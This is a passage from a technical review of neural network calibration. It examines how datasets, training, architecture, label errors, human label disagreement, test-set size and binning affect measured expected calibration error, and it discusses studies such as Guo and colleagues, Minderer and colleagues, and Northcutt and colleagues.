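The same paper has results for other image datasets, and the size of the problem varied widely between them. Street View House Numbers (SVHN) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View, Stanford Cars covers 196 models of car, and Caltech-UCSD Birds covers 200 species. For Cars and Birds, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE before any correction, and the last column is the ECE divided by the test error.

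| Dataset | Network | Training images | Average per class | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-152 | 598,388 | 59,839 | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 45,000 | 4,500 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 45,000 | 450 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 1,300 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 8,041 | 41 | 14.28% | 4.30% | 0.30 |
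| Birds | ResNet-50 | 5,994 | 30 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 45,000 | 4,500 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 45,000 | 450 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |

The ResNet-110's ECE is more than three times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although it was trained on the same number of images from each. A deeper network tested on ImageNet has an error rate not far below the ResNet-110's on CIFAR-100, but only a third of the ECE. ECE on SVHN is so low that a researcher who had tested only on that dataset would have concluded that modern networks need little recalibration.

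Guo and colleagues attribute the low ECE on SVHN to the low error rate there, and say that the ratio of ECE to error is comparable to that on other datasets. A network that gave every image a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so for an overconfident network the ratio shows how close it comes to giving every image full confidence. SVHN's ratio of 0.22 is close to ImageNet's 0.25, but the ratio for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 is more than three times as high, so the low error rate can't fully explain the low ECE on SVHN.

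The paper's evidence on what makes networks overconfident comes from CIFAR-100, the dataset with the highest ECE in the table. Guo and colleagues varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, then the width of a ResNet with 14 layers, and the ECE rose substantially as the networks grew. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network but slightly improved its accuracy. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well after its accuracy had peaked. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality, and they did not repeat these experiments on ImageNet or SVHN.

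Researchers still use these datasets. *h-calibration* (2025) tests a new correction on an established set of 14 tasks, most of which pair the datasets with networks from the 2017 paper, such as ResNet-110 on CIFAR and ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The numbers of images used to fit and test the correction are also the same. Good results on these tasks are mostly evidence that a correction can fix the overconfidence of convolutional networks from 2015 to 2017.

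### Why training raises confidence

An earlier example showed that doubling the logits lowers the loss on an image that the network already classifies correctly. To see when this stops being worthwhile, multiply all of a network's logits by a factor s. The average loss over n training images, and its slope at s = 1, are

$$L(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ln\sum_{k}e^{s z_{ik}}-s\,z_{i,y_i}\Bigr],\qquad L'(1)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k}p_{ik}z_{ik}-z_{i,y_i}\Bigr]$$

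The second bracket is the average logit, weighted by the network's probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. A weighted average can't exceed the largest logit, so the bracket is negative for every correctly classified image, and scaling up the logits reduces the loss on that image. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the bracket is 3.70 − 4 = −0.30 if the first class is correct, but 3.70 − 2 = +1.70 if the second is, so one such error outweighs five correct answers. If all the training images had these logits, scaling them up would stop reducing the loss once about 15% of the images belonged to the second class, which is close to the 13% chance of error implied by the network's probabilities. Guo and colleagues derive the same condition, that the bracket averages zero, for the best temperature on held-out images.

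When a network classifies every training image correctly, there are no misclassified images left on which higher confidence would increase the loss. Confidence keeps rising until training ends or weight decay limits it. The network also tends to produce large logits, and therefore confident predictions, on new images, but some of those predictions are wrong.

Guo and colleagues observed a 110-layer ResNet becoming overconfident as it trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and the test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, the NLL rose again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The temperature needed to correct the network also rose during training. The network's probabilities got worse even as its classifications improved, so using accuracy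 to decide when to stop would have selected an overconfident network.

### What the dataset contributes

The training data determines how soon a network stops making errors on the training set and how many errors it still makes on new images after that. CIFAR-100 encourages overconfidence in large networks because its 45,000 small training images are easy to memorise but provide only 450 examples from which to learn each class. SVHN may be just as easy to fit, but the network classifies 98% of new digits correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence. ImageNet has 29 times as many training images as CIFAR, and a network that still misclassifies a fair number of them is pushed towards lower confidence throughout training.

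Only part of this account has direct experimental support. The LeNet rows are the best evidence that difficult data alone doesn't make a network badly overconfident, and that the network must be large enough to fit the data. LeNet gets 45% of CIFAR-100 wrong, far more than the ResNet, yet its ECE is only 4.85%. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 adds less than two points to LeNet's ECE but twelve to the ResNet's.

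The effect of the number of images per class on overconfidence is an inference. CIFAR-100 has both more classes than CIFAR-10 and fewer images in each, so comparing the two can't separate these effects. The number of images per class also doesn't predict ECE well by itself. Birds has 30 images per class and a much lower ECE than CIFAR-100, though pretraining on ImageNet probably helped. Two text datasets in the 2017 paper come closer to a controlled comparison. With the same three-layer network and a similar number of documents per category (about 450 and 550), the ECE was 8.0% on 20 News and 0.85% on Reuters. The error rates were 20% and 3%, which suggests that difficulty mattered more than quantity in this case.

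The explanation for ImageNet is also an inference, because Guo and colleagues don't give training accuracy for each dataset. The ImageNet experiments differ from the CIFAR ones in image size, network and training procedure as well.

The ambiguity of the images should also matter. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it well known that datasets such as CIFAR contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty, meaning doubt about the label that would remain however good the classifier was. This is consistent with CIFAR's makers leaving out borderline objects such as pickups. On such data, a network can reach near-certainty on the training images without memorising arbitrary labels. If half the images of some kind had one label and half had another, the network would have to either memorise them individually or give a confidence of about 0.5.

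### Whether calibrated designs stay calibrated on other data

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network designs with the lowest ECE on one dataset also do well on others, as they would if calibration were mainly a property of the design. It used networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection for research on automated network design. The paper reports 117,702 unique architectures, but by its own arithmetic that is the number of trained networks. There are 39,234 designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Of the designs, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect and 32,768 in layer width.

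For the comparison between datasets they used the 6,466 wiring patterns and ranked them by ECE on each dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which looks at every pair of networks:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If three networks rank A, B, C on one dataset and A, C, B on another, two of the three pairs are in the same order and τ is 1/3. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

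| Datasets compared | Agreement of the ECE rankings |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | little |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 | none over all designs, negative among the 1,000 most accurate |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 | higher than for the other two pairs |

Tao and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on results from other datasets when they choose a well-calibrated architecture. They find it notable that the results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ "despite their images being the same". The two datasets actually hold different images, but these come from one parent collection and share a format, so the difference is still striking. It also fits the table from Guo and colleagues, in which the same network was far more overconfident with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues got a similar result with eleven vision transformers, but they had started all of them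 from weights trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet16-120 part of that test is less independent.

Some of the disagreement must be noise. The CIFAR-10 results come from 8,000 test images, and for a network with 93% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 0.3 percentage points. If two networks' ECEs differ by less than that, their order is partly due to chance, which pulls τ towards zero. Noise doesn't readily explain a negative value, though.

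The effect of network size also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few increases in size and then improved. On ImageNet16-120 it kept getting worse, and widening every layer from 8 to 64 filters raised the ECE from about 3% to 8%. A plausible explanation is that as networks grow on CIFAR-10, they first become able to fit the training images, which makes them overconfident, and then make fewer errors on new images, which leaves less room for overconfidence. On ImageNet16-120, which is harder, even the largest of these rather small networks may not have got past the first stage. Tao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated. Guo and colleagues' finding that larger networks are worse calibrated therefore holds only for some combinations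 of network and data.

On CIFAR-10, the calibration rankings of networks before and after temperature scaling were almost unrelated. Before scaling, a network's rank depends heavily on how much training has inflated its logits, and a single temperature can undo that inflation. Anyone who claims that one design is better calibrated than another therefore needs to state whether calibration was measured before or after scaling.

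### Newer networks and more pretraining data

Minderer and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet before and after temperature scaling. Before scaling, BiT (a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets), vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer were all more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Some of BiT's calibration advantage was due only to its average confidence. After scaling, its results were in line with those of the ImageNet ResNets that Guo and colleagues had tested, while ViT and MLP-Mixer remained better calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy.

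Within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE and a lower error rate. This confirms a weak form of the 2017 finding, but changing the size of a BiT network never gave it ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration. The kind of pretraining also seemed to matter, since networks pretrained without labels (SimCLR) or on social-media hashtags (ResNeXt-WSL) were worse calibrated for their accuracy than ResNets trained on proper labels.

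Minderer and colleagues made the comparison of pretraining datasets described earlier to test whether the quantity of data explained the differences between families. BiT-R50x1, the network whose ECE barely changed, has 50 layers. The table also includes a larger network, with 101 layers that are three times as wide. All figures are after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining data | Images | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R101x3 |
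|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The larger network's ECE varied more, but in no consistent direction. Because the networks with more data had also trained for longer, Minderer and colleagues then varied the number of images and the number of training steps separately. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated.

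They inferred that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, and speculated that convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about space are a handicap. Their argument against pretraining as the explanation is sound, since 230 times as much pretraining data did not bring BiT's calibration up to ViT's. But ruling out model size and pretraining doesn't establish architecture as the cause, because the families also differ in their training procedures. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the task dataset's size, because every BiT network finished its training on the full 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images.

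The differences are small in practical terms. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed penalty. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of predictions.

### The dispute over transformers

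Several earlier studies had credited transformers with better calibration or robustness than convolutional networks. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) objected that many of the comparisons were unfair, partly because of the training data. One study had compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Another had cut a transformer's training from 300 epochs to 100 to match the convolutional network's, which reduced the transformer's accuracy. The objection about pretraining data doesn't apply to Minderer and colleagues, whose convolutional BiT networks also had large-scale pretraining. However, their study didn't include ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers, because it only appeared in 2022.

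Pinto and colleagues tested published networks that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, without changing their training procedures. In the main test, they resized the images to 256 pixels and cropped the central 224 × 224 for every network. In the supplement, they repeated the test using each network's recommended preprocessing from the timm software library.

| Network | Type | Accuracy, same preparation | ECE | Accuracy, recommended preparation | ECE |
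|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | convolutional | 74.03% | 3.49% | 80.05% | 1.58% |
| BiT-R101x1 | convolutional | 75.85% | 5.10% | 82.04% | 1.16% |
| BiT-R152x4 | convolutional | 78.16% | 9.38% | 84.49% | 6.28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 86.29% | 2.27% | 86.29% | 2.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 78.01% | 1.40% | 77.85% | 1.39% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 84.38% | 1.81% | 84.33% | 1.72% |
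| Swin-B | transformer | 84.71% | 8.40% | 84.81% | 8.52% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 85.83% | 5.50% | 85.95% | 5.65% |

With identical image preparation, the ViT networks have the lowest ECE, but Swin, also a transformer family, has a much higher ECE than ConvNeXt. Whether a network uses convolutions is therefore a poor guide to its calibration. The recommended preparation changes BiT's results greatly and leaves the others almost unchanged. BiT-R101x1's ECE falls from 5.10% to 1.16%, and the network becomes both more accurate and better calibrated than ViT-B/16, after being worse on both measures with identical preparation. The two tests use the same weights and the same ImageNet photographs, but a different crop or size amounts to a mild covariate shift, which here was enough to reverse a comparison between families.

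These figures don't refute Minderer and colleagues outright, because Pinto and colleagues report uncorrected ECEs, whereas the clearest differences between families in the earlier study appeared after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling may remove most of Swin's high ECE. Swin-B was ten points less accurate on ImageNetV2, and its ECE fell from 8.40% to 4.92%, as one would expect of a network that was underconfident on the original images. Hekler and colleagues have reported underconfidence in other recent networks. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt plainly differ in calibration, which still supports an effect of architecture, but the evidence that convolutions harm calibration looks weak.

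Pinto and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21K. It lowered the ECE of the base-size ConvNeXt from 3.33% to 2.87% but raised that of Swin-B from 5.08% to 8.52%, although it made both networks more accurate. This agrees with Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining has no consistent effect on calibration.

### Later tests of training and dataset size

Roschewitz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about pretraining in 2025. Among the networks they trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, as in 2017. They then compared two versions of one medium-sized vision transformer, one that started from random weights and one that started from DINOv2, a model that Meta pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images. The pretrained version was better calibrated. They attribute the improvement to pretraining rather than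 size, since both versions had the same architecture.

The size of the task's own dataset may explain why Roschewitz and colleagues saw a benefit where Minderer and colleagues saw none. ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images already give a network plenty to learn from, while several of the tasks Roschewitz and colleagues used have far fewer. Neither group tested this explanation, and they also used different kinds of pretraining.

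Conclusions about training also depend on which networks a study includes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) checked Minderer and colleagues' finding that longer training worsens calibration. The result held for ResNets similar to theirs, whose average ECE was 0.040 after standard training and 0.085 and 0.103 after two longer procedures. But across a broad set of networks, longer training was associated with better calibration. The two longer ResNet procedures also change the loss function and the way training alters the images, so something other than duration may have raised the ECE. The study found a similar reversal for adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image. This training improved calibration in a narrow set of networks but worsened it in the broad set.

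To test the effect of dataset size directly, one could train the same network on increasingly large subsets of a single image dataset, keeping the classes fixed, and record training accuracy and ECE. If the explanation based on fitting is right, the network trained on the fewest images should stop making training errors early and be the most overconfident.

In the closest recent experiment, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier on between 5% and 100% of a set of examples labelled by a large language model. The ECE was highest with 10% of the examples (9.6%) and lowest with 20% (4.1%), so it did not fall steadily as data increased. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the examples and by 6.6 points with all of them, the opposite of what the fitting explanation predicts. A much simpler classifier based on counts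 of short word sequences also had a higher ECE with all the data (15.9%) than with 5% of it (12.3%).

This is weak evidence against the explanation. The experiment refitted the temperatures for each portion of the data, using as few as 14 examples at the smallest size, so the figures reflect both the classifier and its correction. The differences between sizes were also about as large as those between runs with different random seeds.

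## How label errors, test-set size and binning change the measured calibration error

A network can have a high ECE on images from its own training distribution even if its confidence matches its true accuracy. Label errors, the limited number of test images and the choice of bins can each create a gap between confidence and measured accuracy. If two test sets differ in label quality or size, the same network will have different ECEs on them, and the difference is easily mistaken for an effect of distribution shift.

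### Wrong labels

Suppose a model is right about 98% of images and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.98, but 5% of the test labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the prediction matches the label on 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of the images. (A wrong prediction and a wrong label sometimes coincide, which adds at most 0.1 points.) The model scores about 93% and looks overconfident by 5 points. In general, for a calibrated model with confidence p, K classes and a label error rate of e, random label errors produce a gap of

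$$\text{confidence}-\text{measured accuracy}=e\left(p-\frac{1-p}{K-1}\right)$$

With a thousand classes, this is nearly e × p. The gap is widest for the most confident predictions, and most of a modern network's predictions are in that range.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets for label errors. They used a network's probabilities to estimate how often images of each class carry the label of another, and flagged the images whose labels looked least plausible. Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged image matched the given label, the network's suggested label, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

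| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

At these rates, wrong labels account for little of the 4.6% ECE that Guo and colleagues measured for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and for at most about a third of its 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The true rates are higher, though, because the workers checked only flagged images. For ImageNet, experts also examined one unflagged image from each class and judged 16% of the labels faulty. Northcutt and colleagues used this result to estimate a total error rate of about 20%. More than half of the faulty labels among the unflagged images were incomplete rather than wrong, because the image showed both the labelled object and an object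 from another class.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set. Six networks proposed labels for each image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight proposals side by side. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images because no label survived. Their ReaL accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches any accepted label. A ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones. If its average confidence were 80%, it would be overconfident by about 4 percentage points on the original labels and underconfident by about 3 on the new ones. The two accuracies aren't quite comparable, since ReaL leaves out some images and accepts several labels for others.

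*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest relabelling, in which seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including the 3.8% of images that show none of the thousand classes, and found more than one class in 33.3% of the images. By Volkov and colleagues' count, only 14.9% of images have more than one class under the ReaL labels. Much of the difference comes from the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but gave this up because the answer depended on how hard each annotator looked.

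### When the training labels contain the same errors

The model in the opening example was right 98% of the time with a confidence of 0.98, but a network trained on labels as poor as the test labels may behave differently. If 5% of the training labels are wrong at random, the training loss is lowest when the network's average confidence is about 0.93, provided it doesn't memorise individual errors. Its confidence then matches its measured accuracy on the faulty test labels, and the 5-point gap disappears. Temperature scaling has much the same effect, because the held-out images used to fit the temperature usually have the same kind of labels. But the network still classifies 98% of the objects correctly, so it is underconfident by 5 points.

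The ECE can also fail to reveal systematic label errors. If labellers regularly mistake one snake species for another, a network can learn to make the same mistake with high confidence, and its answer will count as correct because it matches the test label. This is likely with ImageNet, since its training and validation images went through the same labelling procedure, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out.

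There is good evidence that networks learn a dataset's labelling habits. Most ImageNet photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, keyboard and desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label on 29.9% of the images in this class. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched it on 71.1%. It had evidently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

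The 2026 labels show a similar pattern. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old labels with the new ones, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose multimodal model, rose 5.1 points, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, which had ImageNet training, rose only 0.05 points, from 91.33% to 91.38%. Both studies measured accuracy, so the effect on calibration can only be inferred. The results suggest that the original labels make models without ImageNet training look more overconfident than they are, and that they affect ImageNet-trained networks much less because those networks have learned the labels' quirks.

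Northcutt and colleagues report a larger reversal among 34 networks on the ImageNet test images with a clear correction. NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that large networks reproduce label errors more faithfully. The selection of images probably exaggerates the effect, because an image had a clear correction only if the reviewers accepted the label suggested by a ResNet-50, which favours similar networks. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

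Label errors can also look like an effect of shift if the shifted test set has more of them. Volkov and colleagues took images that GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2-g, assigned to the same class. The shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of these images on ImageNet, judged by the new labels, and differed from the label for 11.2% on ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to extra label errors, but that conclusion is probably too strong. The new ImageNet labels accept any prominent object, whereas ImageNetV2 has one label per image, and the two models may also share more mistakes on harder images. Still, if faulty labels caused half of the excess, they would add about 3 points of apparent overconfidence among these images.

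### Images on which people disagree

The correct label for some images is unclear. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort 200 CIFAR-10 test images each into the ten classes. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image by how much the human answers depart from the original label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, so disagreement is concentrated in a minority of images.

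When people disagree about what an image shows, the choice of label determines which network looks calibrated. Suppose that for each image in a group, 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", and the test label is the majority answer. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 is always right by these labels, so it looks underconfident by 0.3, while a network that gives "cat" a probability of 1 looks perfectly calibrated. If the label were instead one person's answer drawn at random, the first network would be calibrated and the second would be overconfident by 0.3.

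Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that this problem also affects temperature scaling. They trained a small network on artificial data with two unambiguous groups of points and a third group whose labels split 70 to 30, and gave every point its majority label. Temperature scaling gave T = 0.62, which raised confidence. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against labels drawn from the full distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the human label distributions gave 3.18.

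*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a July preprint, examines how much this matters in practice. Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and fitted one temperature on held-out images with ordinary labels. He fitted a second on half of CIFAR-10H, choosing the value with the lowest Brier score against the human distributions. This version of the score replaces the one-hot label with the share of people who chose each class. In the cat example, the confident network scores 0.18 and the other scores zero. Dogah then compared the two temperatures on the other half of CIFAR-10H and repeated everything with three random seeds. For language, he did the same with three sizes of BERT on ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per example on whether one sentence follows from another.

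| Data | Models | Brier score lost by fitting on ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | three ResNets | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | three BERT models | 0.045 to 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | three BERT models | 0.074 to 0.134 |

The design almost guarantees the positive loss that Dogah emphasises finding in all nine cases, because the second temperature minimises the score used for the comparison, on data of the same kind, while the first minimises a different loss function on different labels. The size of the loss is more informative. For the ResNet-50, it was 0.003 on a Brier score of 0.139, so the ordinary labels are nearly good enough for CIFAR-10. For images, Dogah's conclusion that the loss grows with network size rests on a rise from 0.002 to 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for the middle network. The losses are far larger for language, but the models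 were right only 50% to 53% of the time on the MNLI part, and Dogah treats the MNLI results on model size as inconclusive.

Whether human disagreement is the right target depends on what the probability is supposed to mean. Peterson and colleagues argue that people's answers are the best available estimate of how likely each class is, given the pixels. But even if only 70% of people call a blurred image a cat, all such images might show cats. A photograph shows whichever animal was in front of the camera, and a biopsy can often settle the diagnosis of a skin lesion, but the question in ChaosNLI may have no answer beyond what competent readers think. The shares of human answers are also rough estimates, since a share of 0.7 based on 51 answers has a standard error of 0.06.

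Distributions of human labels seem useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images at a time, using either the human distributions or the ordinary labels. On other CIFAR-10 images, the human distributions cut the average NLL from 0.7 to 0.5. On shrunken ImageNet photographs of related animals and objects, such as zebras for the horse class, they cut it from 2.9 to 1.8. Both tests used ordinary labels, so the benefit didn't depend on changing the test labels.

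### Too few images

Perfect labels would not bring a calibrated model's measured ECE down to zero, because accuracy in a small sample varies by chance. Take a bin with n images, all with confidence p, and a model that is right about each with probability p. The accuracy in the bin has a mean of p and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The ECE takes the absolute value of the difference between accuracy and confidence, so chance deviations above and below p don't cancel. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), which gives

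$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}-p\bigr|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

If all the bins hold the same number of images and have the same p, this is also the expected ECE. The table uses 15 bins and p = 0.8.

| Test images | Example | Images per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | ImageNet validation set | 3,333 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10, ImageNetV2 | 667 | 0.012 |
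| 2,000 | CIFAR-10.1, the new test set of Recht and colleagues | 133 | 0.028 |
| 156 | BreastMNIST, a common breast-ultrasound benchmark | 10 | 0.10 |

Real bins differ in confidence, and equal-width bins rarely hold equal numbers of images. The simplified case gives the highest expected ECE for a given overall accuracy and number of bins, so the true figures will be lower. If all 10,000 images fell into a single bin, the expected ECE would be 0.003 instead of 0.012. The normal approximation is accurate enough even for the smallest test set. For ten images, an exact calculation gives 0.097 and the formula gives 0.101.

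A perfectly calibrated model's ECE should therefore rise, perhaps from 0.006 to 0.012, between the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the 10,000 in ImageNetV2, even without distribution shift. Lower accuracy on the new images would raise it a little more, because p(1 − p), the variance of whether a prediction is correct, grows as the probability p of being correct approaches 0.5. A simple precaution is to compute the in-distribution ECE on a random subset the same size as the shifted test set.

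Chance also limits how precisely we can rank good methods. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the formula gives an ECE of up to 0.7% under perfect calibration, so the 0.54% that Xie and colleagues report for EUA-Cal there may be as low as the test can reliably measure. Chance affects large calibration errors much less. If every bin in a test set of 10,000 images has a true gap of two standard deviations, about 0.03, chance raises the measured ECE by only about 1%. On small test sets, well and badly calibrated models can have almost the same expected ECE. With 156 images and an accuracy of 0.8, a model that is overconfident by 5 points everywhere has an expected ECE of about 0.107, compared with 0.099 for a perfectly calibrated one.

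### The number of bins

Using fewer bins puts more images in each and reduces the chance error, but it also hides real calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.81 and are right 86% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 84% of the time. Both groups are off by 0.05, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. Coarse binning can only lower the ECE, while having few images per bin raises it on average, so the measured value may be above or below the true one.

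Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins can reverse the relation between accuracy and calibration. They applied temperature scaling to BiT networks that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining, then computed each network's ECE on the same 40,000 ImageNet images with 15, 100 and 5,000 bins. The more accurate networks had higher ECE with 15 bins (2,667 images per bin) but lower ECE with 5,000 bins (8 images per bin).

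The formula for a calibrated model shows why. Compare a network that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time:

| Bins | Images per bin | Chance error at 80% accuracy | Chance error at 70% accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,667 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.016 |

The two BiT networks in the earlier comparison of pretraining data differed in ECE by roughly 0.01. With 15 bins, chance adds too little to hide a difference of this size. With 5,000 bins, it penalises the less accurate network by more than the real difference, and the order reverses. Minderer and colleagues identify a further effect by working with squared gaps, for which the chance error in a bin is exactly

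$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A]+\mathrm{Var}[C]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C,A]\bigr)$$

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. The last term reduces the error if the more confident predictions within a bin are also more often correct, which tends to be so for accurate networks.

The result for BiT reversed with 5,000 bins for 40,000 images, or 8 images per bin. Studies wouldn't normally use that many bins, but the usual 15 bins leave about 10 images in each when the test set has only 156 images.

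### Remedies and their limits

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap expected from chance. For squared gaps, it can subtract acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1) in each bin. If a bin has 100 images, an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.76, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0018, so there is no sign of miscalibration in this bin. The corrected value can be negative, which is awkward to report, and taking a square root to return to the scale of the ECE brings back some of the bias. The correction also can't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

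Simulating a perfectly calibrated model is often easier than using the formula. The simulation draws a random label for each image from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats both steps a thousand times. The average is the ECE that chance alone would produce with the network's actual confidences and bins, without the formula's simplifications. This shows whether the measured ECE is higher than chance would explain, but not how large the network's true calibration error is.

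Proper scores such as the Brier score and the NLL do not use bins, and their expected value does not depend on the size of the test set. Minderer and colleagues found that the relations between families of networks were largely the same under ECE, NLL and the Brier score. Researchers can also compute these scores against human label distributions, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) does on CIFAR-10H with NLL as its main measure. However, proper scores mix calibration with accuracy, and wrong labels distort them too. A correct prediction that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001 has an NLL of 6.9, so if this happens on 5% of the test set, it adds 0.35 to the average. That is more than four times the improvement from temperature scaling in Chidambaram and Ge's ImageNet example.

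Confidence intervals show how much a result might change with another sample of images. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new test sets at random from the existing one and recomputes the ECE for each. These resampled sets contain the original set's chance errors plus new ones, so their ECEs tend to be too high, and the interval will almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs unless the researcher trains the network several times.

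For a small test set, the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy is a safer measure than the ECE. It uses no bins or absolute values, so chance doesn't push it upwards, although overconfidence in one range of confidence can cancel underconfidence in another. With 156 images and an accuracy of 0.8, its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so overconfidence of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

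## What artificially corrupted images test

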